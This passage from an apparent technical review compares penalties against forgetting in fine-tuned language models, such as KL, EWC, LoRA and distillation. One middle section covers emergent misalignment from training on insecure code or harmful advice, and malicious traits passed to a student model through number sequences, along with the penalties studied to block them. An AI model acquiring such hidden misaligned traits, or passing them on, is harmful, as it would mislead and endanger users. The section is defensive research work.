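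The coverage guarantee described earlier for chi-squared penalties also holds for χPO. It concerns reward on the preference task and implies that χPO is never much worse than the reference model. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO can't provide the same guarantee for general language models. The SFT term could still succeed in the refusal experiment, because a method can work on a particular dataset without a guarantee for all of them. In a practical test by Yuan and colleagues, the SFT term raised DPO's chat win rate from 24.3% to 26.1%, a smaller gain than HyPO's. The χPO experiments compare it with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, which also tests the preference task rather than older skills.

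### Does DPO preserve more than supervised fine-tuning?

*CapTrack* (2026) compared DPO with supervised instruction fine-tuning, matching the amount of data, the mix of subjects and the training settings. DPO caused substantially less forgetting. The paper attributes this partly to the reference model, which it describes as an implicit constraint on updates.

The experiment supports choosing DPO over SFT when forgetting is the main concern, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model. DPO also learns from rejected responses, and its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, whereas SFT raises the probability of every supplied token. Using the same training settings also doesn't ensure equal gains on the new task. A direct test would train DPO with and without Δ_ref, tune both versions, and compare how well they retain older skills when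 they have learned the preferences equally well.

*Style-Debiased DPO* found only small declines on six general benchmarks for all the preference methods it tested, with no clear difference between the methods. Most of the decline came from an earlier stage of training on new documents. But half of the preference training data was replayed general material, and the experiment did not separate the effect of that replay from the effect of the loss function.

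## When fine-tuning has harmful side effects, does the penalty block those or the lesson itself?

Besides erasing old skills, fine-tuning can give a model harmful habits that its training examples never show. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) recount in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also made racist and sexist remarks and suggested self-harm in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

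Researchers can measure the lesson and the side effect separately, the lesson by how often the model behaves badly on the subject of its training and the side effect by how often it does so on other subjects. A protective penalty should reduce only the side effect, while one that merely resists change should reduce both.

### Four kinds of bad advice

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of about 6,000 examples each. One contained insecure code, and the others contained subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. In some runs they added a KL penalty (λ = 0.1) with the original model as the reference, computed only on the training examples.

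GPT-4o-mini then scored each model's answers to 24 general questions and to 30 unseen questions on the training subject. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The "mixed data" remedy uses no penalty and instead adds 5% extra examples of ordinary, helpful answers to the bad ones.

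| Training data | General: no penalty | General: KL | General: mixed data | Lesson: no penalty | Lesson: KL | Lesson: mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.80 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 21.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 18.23 |

The penalty blocked the side effect more than the lesson. It removed 90% to 92% of the general misalignment on every dataset, but also between 31% (medical) and 62% (legal) of the trained behavior. The pattern was the same for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, where the penalty cut general misalignment on the legal data from 40.83% to 5.83% and the trained behavior from 31.33% to 7.67%.

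The penalty also kept the models coherent. After ordinary fine-tuning on the legal data, 22.67% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 2.25% with the penalty. Incoherent answers never count as misaligned, so the table understates how much of the lesson the penalty blocked. Among coherent answers to legal questions, the misaligned share was about 33% without the penalty and 9% with it.

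Mixing in helpful examples removed slightly more of the general misalignment than the penalty did and left the lesson intact. A model can therefore learn the narrow behavior without the broad one, and the penalty's damage to the lesson was avoidable. The results depended on which examples were mixed in. The table's figures come from examples to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than the original model does. A random 5% sample also preserved the lesson, but it left 4.42% general misalignment on the medical data and made the security model less coherent. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 5% of selected examples reduced misalignment less than the penalty did on three of the four general tests. With 50%, general misalignment was below 0.5% on all four datasets.

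Kaczér and colleagues also tested LDIFS, a feature-space penalty on the squared distance between the two models' internal activations at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect. On the legal data, general misalignment was 26.75% and the trained behavior 22.03%, both close to the results without a penalty. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 1.0 made little difference. It was most likely too weak throughout this range to constrain the model, in which case these runs are poor evidence about feature-space penalties in general.

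### A lighter penalty

The researchers chose λ = 0.1 as a compromise after trying several strengths. Each cell below gives general misalignment first and the trained behavior second, in percent.

| λ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.08 / 52.50 | 23.50 / 22.10 | 15.38 / 53.43 | 19.62 / 16.70 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 / 50.23 | 18.38 / 19.57 | 10.25 / 52.53 | 13.79 / 15.13 |
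| 0.3 | 0.04 / 7.46 | 0.04 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 6.60 | 0.08 / 3.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 / 5.68 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.00 / 2.67 |

At λ = 0.03, the code model lost 87% of its general misalignment and almost none of the lesson. The medical model lost about half of its general misalignment and none of the lesson. These two results look like protection. On the legal data, the same penalty removed only 27% of the general misalignment, along with 14% of the lesson. By λ = 0.3, little of the misalignment or the lesson remained on any dataset.

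The evidence lacks a comparison with unpenalized training that stops early or uses a lower learning rate. If general misalignment develops later in training than the lesson does, stopping early might separate them as well as a penalty does. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong run that stayed better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. So changing the schedule is probably not an easy way to teach the lesson without the side effect. But penalized runs usually end with a higher training loss, and the search doesn't rule out equally good unpenalized runs at that higher loss.

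Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure reliably. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and traced one apparent effect, a rapid return to good behavior, largely to response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. When Kaczér and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore a subset of their results, the ranking of the methods stayed the same but the absolute scores changed. Each of their scores also comes from a single run. Scoring error is unlikely to explain a 90% reduction on all four datasets, but it could explain the smaller differences between methods.

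### Harmless lessons

Few developers would regret a model's failure to learn bad legal advice. Kaczér and colleagues therefore trained models on three harmless tasks as well.

The first, OpSwap, changes the meaning of arithmetic symbols. If + means multiply and × means add, then (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. The second, FoQA, asks questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and the model must extract the answer from the passage. The third uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. All scores are percentages, and the last column shows the effect of mixing in a random 5% of ordinary examples.

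| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL, strength 0.1 | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpSwap, normal meanings | 40.82 | 37.00 | 48.20 | 35.90 |
| OpSwap, + and × swapped | 0.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 28.52 |
| OpSwap, more symbols swapped | 1.00 | 34.30 | 1.00 | 35.10 |
| OpSwap, all four reassigned | 0.00 | 37.68 | 0.00 | 38.17 |
| FoQA | 0.00 | 41.60 | 44.55 | 40.90 |
| GSM8K, with GRPO | 66.33 | 90.66 | 87.66 | 91.30 |

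The penalty lowered GSM8K accuracy by three points, about the standard deviation of the unpenalized runs across three random seeds. Stronger penalties clearly resisted the change. Accuracy was 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1.0, below where the model had started.

On FoQA, the penalized model scored 44.55%, while five runs of plain fine-tuning averaged 40.68% with a standard deviation of 0.71. The benefit is probably real, even though the penalized score comes from one run. The penalty may have limited overfitting to a small dataset.

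The swapped symbols in OpSwap gave the opposite result, and the penalized model scored exactly the same on all three versions as it had before training. A low starting score alone can't explain the failure, because FoQA scores also started at zero. One difference is that a FoQA answer is a phrase from the passage, and the original model may give that phrase a fairly high probability even when it would word its reply differently. In OpSwap, the original model should give a high probability to answers that use the ordinary meaning of a plus sign.

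### Why did a penalty of 0.1 block one task completely?

The earlier formula for rare answers assumes a reward that can't exceed 1, so it doesn't apply directly to OpSwap. SFT minimizes −ln p, where p is the probability of the token in the training example, and this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. SFT therefore pushes much harder toward a rare token than a bounded reward does.

Suppose the reference model gives the required token a probability of q. Adding λ times the KL divergence at that token and setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of p:

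- under forward KL, p = (1 + λq) / (1 + λ);
- under reverse KL, the p for which ln( p/(1 − p) ) = ln( q/(1 − q) ) + 1/(λp).

With λ = 0.1 and q equal to one in a million, p is 0.91 under forward KL and 0.69 under reverse KL. A model that had to get three such tokens right would succeed 75% of the time under forward KL and 32% under reverse KL, so neither direction alone predicts a score of zero. Kaczér and colleagues write the penalty as D_KL(θ, θ₀), where θ is the model in training and θ₀ the original, and do not specify the direction.

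The paper also doesn't specify how the code averages the divergence, which could matter more. Training code usually averages the SFT loss over tokens. If the code summed the KL divergence over tokens instead of averaging it, the penalty on a 40-token answer would be 40 times as strong, equivalent to λ = 4.

| KL over a 40-token answer | Direction | Best p for one rare token | Chance of three in a row |
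|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, like the SFT loss | forward | 0.91 | 75% |
| Averaged, like the SFT loss | reverse | 0.69 | 32% |
| Summed | forward | 0.20 | 0.8% |
| Summed | reverse | 0.02 | 0.002% |

The medical results hint that the penalty was stronger than its coefficient suggests. If the averages matched and the penalty used forward KL, λ = 1 would give the training data and the reference model equal weight in every next-token prediction. Such a model would probably give harmful medical advice fairly often, since fine-tuning without a penalty produced it 51.73% of the time, but the measured rate at λ = 1 was 0.79%. This is only a hint because the harmfulness of a whole answer does not depend in a simple way on its token probabilities.

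The scoring could also hide partial learning. OpSwap counts only exact matches with the correct answer and averages over ten sampled answers per question. A model that used the new meaning 20% of the time at each of three steps would score only 0.8%, even though its behavior at each step had changed a great deal. The zeros therefore show that the penalized model could not do the task, but it may still have partly learned the new meaning.

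Training may also have stopped too soon. Even without a penalty, the model reached only 30% to 38% on the swapped versions, so it had not mastered the rule. A penalty that slowed learning could have kept it from picking up the rule at all in the single pass through the data. The published OpSwap results cover only λ = 0.1. The model might well have learned the new meanings at λ = 0.01 or 0.03, which left the lesson mostly intact on the bad-advice datasets.

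### Traits hidden in number sequences

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to the trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, instructed a "teacher" copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be malicious and had it generate number sequences. They removed the instruction and any visible traces of it, then used SFT to train a "student" copy on the sequences. The student started to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The lesson here, reproducing numbers, is harmless, and the misalignment is a harmful side effect.

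Researchers tested a KL penalty at a range of strengths and compared it with what they call corridor regularization, a penalty on one trait direction. Both penalties use the original model as the reference.

| Training | Misaligned answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55 | 99.87 |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.29 | 99.16 |
| KL, λ = 1.0 | 20.06 | 96.36 |
| KL, λ = 1.5 | 13.58 | 93.38 |
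| KL, λ = 2.0 | 9.87 | 91.11 |
| KL, λ = 5.0 | 3.57 | 87.55 |
| Trait-direction penalty | 6.45 | 99.88 |

With the KL penalty, each reduction in misalignment came with a loss of accuracy, up to 12.3 points at λ = 5. The trait-direction penalty avoided that loss. Its misalignment rate varied widely between the three random seeds (standard deviation 5.25 points), so the difference in misalignment between it and the strongest KL penalty is not reliable, but the difference in accuracy is much clearer.

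That accuracy is hard to interpret because it partly reflects memorization of arbitrary numbers. The researchers measured it on the training sequences, which the student had seen ten times. Coefficients are again hard to compare between studies. At λ = 5, fifty times the value that blocked OpSwap, the student still learned most of its task. This may be partly because the studies averaged differently, but the teacher was also the same model as the reference apart from its instruction, so its numbers were probably not very unlikely under the reference.

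### Penalizing one direction

To build the narrower penalty, Liu and colleagues wrote a fixed set of questions with possible answers, some of which express the trait. They recorded the original model's log-probabilities for these answers under instructions that induce the trait and under neutral ones. They used the differences to calculate weights, w, that combine all the log-probabilities into one number for the trait.

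During training, they recompute that number every five steps, without any special instruction, and measure the drift from the original model:

δ = w · (ℓ − ℓ_ref),

where ℓ and ℓ_ref list the two models' log-probabilities for the answers. The penalty is zero while δ stays between −τ and τ, a range based on the normal variation between questions. Outside it, the penalty grows with the square of the excess. The student can therefore change its number sequences as much as it likes, provided that its answers to the trait questions don't drift in this one direction.

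Unlike the KL penalty, this penalty covers only one direction of change and uses questions outside the training data. A KL penalty on the same trait questions would have helped separate the effects of these two differences, but the comparison includes only the usual KL penalty on the training data. Other controls partly separate them. When the hidden trait was a fondness for owls, SFT produced owl answers 15.4% of the time, and the trait-direction penalty cut this to 2.0%. Penalizing a random direction at right angles to the owl direction left the rate at 13.0%, so adding a penalty on those questions was not enough by itself. But penalizing a direction built from shuffled animal labels reduced the rate to 2.6%. The penalty evidently has to cover the right kind of change, but the exact direction may matter less than the method's logic suggests.

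In the malicious-response runs, the method held the average measured drift at zero, but 6.45% of answers were still misaligned, so that average doesn't capture the whole trait. For animal preferences in Llama-3.1-8B, the method lowered task accuracy by about four points. Developers also have to know in advance which trait to guard against.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a similar approach against emergent misalignment, but penalized internal features instead of output probabilities. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after it learned to give bad financial advice. Using a tool that breaks one layer's activations into tens of thousands of features, they looked for features that caused misalignment when strengthened in the original model and repaired it when reversed in the misaligned one. They chose 20 and penalized them only for moving further in the harmful direction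 than they did in the reference model.

The same 20 features worked for all six subjects tested, including health, law and insecure code. On average, general misalignment fell by 93%, while the trained behavior fell by only 4% relative to its unpenalized level. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. At a comparable level of trained behavior, penalizing these features reduced misalignment more than a KL penalty did. Penalizing random features gave little or no such benefit. LDIFS probably failed on similar datasets at least partly because it spread its penalty over all activations, most of which have nothing to do with misalignment.

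### When the penalty ends or training continues

A model that a penalty has steered to a narrow lesson may not stay there if training continues without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues summarize a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, which reports that general misalignment requires smaller parameter changes than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. Soligo and colleagues suppressed the general form with a KL penalty, but it returned after a little further training without the penalty.

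In the two-weight model described earlier, removing the penalty would not undo its effect. A strong penalty on the old task leads to weights that also solve the new task perfectly, so no loss remains to change them. A language model's SFT loss almost never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it once the penalty is gone, and the easiest way to do so apparently leads back to general misalignment. Here the penalty protected good behavior by changing which solution the model reached, but the protection lasted only as long as the penalty did. A customer who later fine-tuned the model on similar data without a penalty could undo it.

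Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that general misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties, when they trained for more than the single pass through the data used in their main runs. It returned even when they froze all the layers after the penalized one, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. But replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's as the fine-tuned model wrote its answers eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, probably in features the penalty didn't cover. The researchers then searched the misaligned model for such features and repeated the longer training with those penalized too, and misalignment stayed lower.

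## Do penalties on weights protect old skills better than penalties on outputs?

Experiments don't support a general preference for penalties on weights or penalties on outputs. The data behind a penalty, and how selectively it restricts different directions of change, seem to matter more. Most of the penalties discussed so far compare two models' outputs or internal features. An older family compares their weights, which requires no prompts during training and so might help protect skills that the training prompts never use.

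### What each method holds still

Let δ be the difference between the trained model's weights and the reference model's, with one entry δ_i per weight.

- An L2 penalty adds (λ/2) Σ δ_i² to the loss. It holds every weight near its old value with equal force. (Ordinary weight decay pulls weights toward zero instead.)
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the importance-weighted penalty of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, adds (λ/2) Σ F_i δ_i². The importance F_i is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to weight i, measured on data from the old task.
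- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change in each weight matrix to a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This is a restriction and not a penalty, because BA can grow as large as training makes it, but it can respond to only eight independent directions of its input.
- Distillation from the old model is the forward-KL output penalty that Li and Hoiem used, usually computed on the training batch. The weights may move any distance if those outputs stay similar.

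### EWC as an approximation to KL divergence

EWC is closely related to an output penalty on the old task. Take a prompt from that task, and let g be the gradient of ln π(y | x) with respect to the weights and H its matrix of second derivatives, both evaluated at the reference model. After a small weight change δ,

ln π(y | x) ≈ ln π_ref(y | x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The forward KL is the average of ln π_ref − ln π over the reference model's responses, or −E[g]·δ − ½ δᵀE[H]δ. The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 for any weights, and differentiating that sum once gives E[g] = 0. Differentiating it again gives −E[H] = E[ggᵀ]. This last matrix is the Fisher information, F, so

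KL(π_ref ‖ π) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij δ_i δ_j.

Averaging F over the old task's prompts gives a penalty on old-task KL that can be computed during later training without those prompts. But F has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ entries for a model with 1.5 billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries, one per weight, so it discards all information about whether changes to two weights reinforce or cancel each other.

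In the earlier two-weight example, the old task depends on the sum of the two weight changes, so every entry of F is 1. The full penalty is ½(δ₁ + δ₂)², while the diagonal penalty is ½(δ₁² + δ₂²), the same as L2. The change that learns the new task without forgetting the old one is (−1, 1). Its full penalty is 0, but its diagonal penalty is 1, ten times the diagonal penalty on the unprotected solution (0.2, 0.4).

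The table shows the effect on training. The second row changes the old task so that it depends mostly on the first weight.

| Old task's sensitivities | No penalty | L2, λ = 5 | Diagonal EWC, λ = 5 | Full Fisher, very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | gain 1, forgetting 0.6 | gain 0.5, forgetting 0.3 | gain 0.5, forgetting 0.3 | gain 1, forgetting 0 |
| (1, 0.1) | gain 1, forgetting 0.24 | gain 0.5, forgetting 0.12 | gain 0.99, forgetting 0.05 | gain 1, forgetting 0 |

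In the first row, L2 and diagonal EWC reduce both the gain on the new task and the forgetting of the old one, as stopping training halfway would. In the second row, EWC does protect the old task, because it shifts the learning onto the weight that the old task hardly uses. L2 never does this, because in this model it only shortens the step. So whether EWC protects anything depends on how unevenly the old task relies on individual weights.

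### Learning new facts without losing old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of penalty directly, using short questions about facts such as a country's capital or a book's language. Before training, the researchers put each question to the model 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did.

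The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. They measured learning by accuracy on the unknown facts, and forgetting by accuracy on other known facts held out of training. Under plain SFT, held-out accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed near 96%, so learning new facts caused the loss.

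For distillation, the reference was a frozen copy of the model after one epoch of training on known facts alone. The model was then trained on the full mixture with a forward KL penalty (λ = 1) computed on the same batch. The table gives each method's final accuracy in percent at its best setting.

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Weight decay | 90.9 | 80.4 |
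| L2 toward a snapshot | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| EWC | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Distillation lost only about 2 points of held-out accuracy from the peak and learned almost as much. The weight-space methods all ended with held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%. Strengthening EWC to λ = 10⁵ raised its held-out accuracy to 86.9%, still below distillation, and the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The pattern was similar for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where held-out accuracy ended at about 85% with plain SFT and 95% with distillation.

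EWC may have been at a disadvantage here because Kaplan and colleagues could not measure its importance scores on the original pretraining data and instead estimated them from a sample of the known facts. However, that sample came from the same kinds of question as the held-out facts, so it should have been a reasonable substitute.

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts in a different way, by blocking new ones. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, held-out accuracy was 93.1% and accuracy on known training facts was 94.6%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as training everything. Attention-only training is therefore useful when developers want a new format or style and no new facts. It was less reliable in the larger models, where the researchers had to train only a single attention projection,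 one of the matrices inside the attention layers, to get the same stability.

They also fine-tuned the smaller model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. After five epochs, accuracy on held-out facts was 79.5% with plain SFT, 85.2% with distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. But plain SFT had reached 86.9% after three epochs, so stopping there would have retained the facts as well as distillation did. The model's chat quality might have been lower at that point than after the fourth epoch, which the researchers chose for comparing chat quality. With only 229 held-out questions, differences of a point or two mean little.

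### Why was the penalty selective?

The linearized model predicts that a penalty on training outputs will reduce learning and forgetting by the same factor. In the main experiment, distillation cut forgetting from about 15 points to 2 while reducing new learning by only 1.2 points.

Kaplan and colleagues' explanation starts with overlap between new facts and old ones. They invented place names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and taught the model which country each was in, then did the same with random identifiers. With a million new facts, held-out accuracy fell by 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, forgetting rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the new names' internal representations became more similar to those of real cities.

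They describe factual memory as a matrix that maps a representation of the subject, k, to scores for possible answers. A training step on a new fact adds roughly

η · (u − ū) · kᵀ,

where η is the learning rate, u is the vector for the correct answer and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The step changes the scores for another subject in proportion to the overlap between the two subjects' k vectors. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes "Greece" more likely as an answer about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a KL penalty directly suppresses such changes in scores, whereas an L2 penalty takes no account of which facts overlap.

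This explains well which facts are at risk, but it doesn't fully explain why the new learning survived. In the same linear memory, halving the update for Bergadena would halve both the new learning and its effect on Milan. Something else must have kept the two from shrinking together, and there are at least four possible explanations.

**Accuracy depends only on the top answer.** This could reconcile the result with the linear prediction. With λ = 1 and no temperature adjustment, the distribution that minimizes the penalized loss is an equal mixture of the training label and the reference model's predictions. A new answer that had almost no probability under the reference model rises to about 0.5, and a wrong answer that had 0.4 drops to 0.2. The new answer ranks first, so it counts as fully learned, even though plain SFT would have pushed its probability toward 1.

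Forgetting has a similar threshold. Suppose a new answer must gain 4 nats on its main rival to overtake it, and it gains 16 under plain SFT and 5 under penalized training. If 30% of each shift carries over to a similar old question, the wrong answer there gains 4.8 nats under plain SFT and 1.5 under penalized training. If the old answer led by 3 nats, it is lost under plain SFT but survives under penalized training. The penalty shrinks learning and forgetting by the same factor, but only the measured forgetting changes, because the new answer overtakes its rival either way.

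Two results fit this explanation. Accuracy on facts that the original model got right only some of the time, which presumably had smaller leads, fell more under plain SFT, from 64% to 43%. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, that a related quantity, the correct token's lead relative to the spread of the wrong tokens' scores, broadly tracked which of two pretraining methods produced models with the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Neither result tests the explanation directly, which would require comparing the log-probabilities of new and old answers, not just accuracy. The threshold also can't fully explain the results, because a stronger L2 penalty should have benefited from it too, but that penalty reduced learning.

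Half the batch consisted of known facts involving the same relations as the held-out facts, so on that half the penalty worked much like a penalty on retention prompts. Plain SFT used the same examples, but its labels specify only the correct answer, not the relative probabilities of the others. This explanation is plausible but untested. Applying the penalty to the unknown facts alone would test it.

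**Many output distributions give the right answer.** The penalty can favor the one closest to the reference, as in the earlier example with two acceptable outputs. Some direct evidence comes from the experiment with 10,000 invented places, where Kaplan and colleagues applied the KL penalty to only the reference model's 76 most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. This reduced forgetting to about 3 points, as the full penalty did. Using 76 random tokens left it at about 10 points, the same as plain SFT. Because of the rescaling, a new answer outside the 76 most likely tokens can gain probability without being penalized, so the penalty mainly preserves the old proportions among plausible answers.

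With the original model as the reference, training was much slower and held-out accuracy was the lowest of all the snapshots tested. The original model had not yet learned to answer in the required format, so a penalty toward it presumably resisted learning the task itself. A snapshot after one epoch, which had already learned the format, was the best reference, and later ones did steadily worse. But a suitable reference is not enough by itself, because the L2 penalty also used a lightly trained snapshot and retained much less.

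### Forgetting along a few output directions

Hidekel and Raviv, whose formula for predicting forgetting was discussed earlier, also offer an explanation for why EWC can fail. They measured how a small network's outputs on an old task changed as it learned new digits. Of 500 possible directions, each a combination of old-task outputs, one accounted for 78% of the squared change and six together accounted for 97%. When they applied the formula to a random training target of the same size, the predicted change was spread over more than a hundred directions. The new task therefore largely determined which combinations of old-task outputs changed.

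Their spectral penalty covers only these vulnerable directions. After the network learns an old task, they find the k output directions that weight changes can move most easily, u₁ to u_k, which are the leading eigenvectors of J_A J_Aᵀ. During later training they add

(μ/k) · Σ_j ( u_j · [f_A − f_A,ref] )²,

where f_A and f_A,ref are the current and old outputs on stored examples of the old task. All other output directions are free to change.

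The next table shows results after training on five tasks in sequence, with one output layer shared by all the classes. Accuracy is measured on all five tasks after training ends, and forgetting is the average drop in accuracy. Both are percentages.

| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: forgetting | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.7 | 99.6 | 17.5 | 85.8 |
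| EWC | 19.8 | 99.5 | 18.7 | 88.7 |
| Distillation | 80.3 | 23.9 | 29.0 | 77.4 |
| Spectral penalty | 77.9 | 11.3 | 32.0 | 51.6 |

EWC was no better than no penalty. In a single transition between tasks, it roughly halved the drift in both the vulnerable directions and the other directions, so it slowed change without redirecting it. The spectral penalty removed almost all the drift in the vulnerable directions.

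EWC's importance scores agreed almost perfectly with each weight's influence on the vulnerable directions (a rank correlation of 0.996), so inaccurate scores don't explain its failure. Hidekel and Raviv conclude that selective protection requires a penalty on outputs. That may go too far, because in a linear model the full Fisher penalty is the same as a penalty on old-task outputs. The problem in the two-weight example was treating each weight separately. However, gradient projection, which blocks whole directions in weight space, did no better than EWC when they tested it on a 100-class task. Both scored about 10%, compared with about 40% for distillation and the spectral penalty.

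Distillation and the spectral penalty also had an advantage in this comparison because both used stored examples of the old tasks throughout later training. The spectral penalty was more accurate than distillation with 20 stored digit examples (71.8% versus 67.1%) but less accurate with 200 (88.3% versus 92.4%). Concentrating the penalty on a few directions apparently helps most when there is little old data.

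The shared output layer explains most of EWC's failure. After training on one new digit task, the EWC network assigned 98.7% of old images to new classes, but it was right 84.4% of the time when limited to the old classes. When Hidekel and Raviv gave each task its own output layer, EWC's accuracy on the photographs rose to 88.4%, close to distillation's 89.2%, and EWC forgot less than distillation did (1.2 points compared with 4.6). Language models share one output vocabulary across tasks, but their prompts usually indicate the task, so it isn't obvious which version resembles them more.

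The theory assumes squared-error training as well as the linearity discussed earlier. The networks in the table were small, and Hidekel and Raviv list instruction tuning of language models among the cases where their assumptions fail. Their results are a reason to expect diagonal penalties to be unselective, but they don't show how much this matters in a large model.

### When weight penalties did better

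In a translation experiment, EWC, a weight penalty, beat an output penalty. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on a million Amharic–English sentence pairs and tested it on eight general benchmarks, including mathematics, code and instruction following. For each method, they tried several settings and kept the one with the highest sum of the two scores below. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality.

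| Method | Translation (COMET) | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.6 | 44.9 |
| Plain SFT | 71.5 | 38.6 |
| KL penalty on translation data | 71.2 | 39.7 |
| LoRA | 67.2 | 39.6 |
| General instructions mixed in | 69.1 | 40.7 |
| EWC, importance from general instructions | 70.9 | 42.4 |

EWC avoided more than half of the loss of general ability and gave up only 0.6 points of translation quality, while the KL penalty avoided about a sixth of the loss. But EWC's importance scores came from 75,000 general instructions, whereas the KL penalty used only translation prompts. The comparison therefore reflects the difference in data as much as the difference between penalizing weights and penalizing outputs. Applying the KL penalty to the same general instructions would separate the two effects.

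EWC did not protect every skill. Scholz and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Spanish and English. With EWC, the model again kept most of its general ability, but it followed requests for a formal tone or a particular grammatical gender almost as poorly as it did after plain SFT. Among the methods tested at this stage, only mixing examples of those requests into the training data preserved this skill.

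Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, also found a benefit from weight penalties. They measured each weight's importance on the Pile, a large general text collection, then fine-tuned LLaMA-3 and GPT-J with LoRA on three sets of science, medical and physical-reasoning questions. Their own method scores each weight by how much changes to it reduced the loss during earlier training on the Pile, and penalizes some layers more than others.

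On the physical-reasoning questions, plain LoRA raised LLaMA-3's perplexity on general text from 4.94 to 5.43. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Perplexity was 4.98 with EWC and 4.90 with the new penalty. Accuracy was 48.8% for plain LoRA, 48.5% for EWC and 51.1% for the new penalty. Training on the Pile first and then on the questions without a penalty gave a perplexity of 5.58, so the extra general training doesn't explain the benefit. Perplexity is a narrow measure of retention, because a model could keep it low while losing a specific skill. Song and colleagues report that computing EWC's importance scores took about 26 hours per model on one GPU, compared with a little over one hour for the new penalty's scores.

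*Fora* (2026) restricts weight updates using directions in weight space, rather than treating each weight separately. It derives these directions from the model's internal activations on examples of the skill to be kept. This preserved skills better than directions derived from the weights alone and better than standard regularization, with a small loss on the new task in one of three settings. An ablation indicated that the improvement came from the source of the directions. The method restricts weights, but the restriction depends on how the model behaves on the old skill.

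### Penalizing features only beyond a budget

L2, EWC and KL penalties all apply to even the smallest change. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, tried a penalty that, like the trait-direction penalty described earlier, starts only when a change exceeds a set budget. They measured change with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations into features, as the tool in *BLOCK-EM* did. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. If d_i is the average drift of feature i and ε is the budget, the penalty is proportional to

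max(0, d_i − ε)².

They set the drift budget ε at the 90th percentile of the drift measured when training on the first task without a penalty, so the penalty mainly affects unusually large changes. A second term penalizes features relevant to the new task if they move too little, which is meant to stop the model from avoiding forgetting by learning nothing. EWC is the special case that penalizes changes in weights instead of features, sets the budget to zero and omits the second term.

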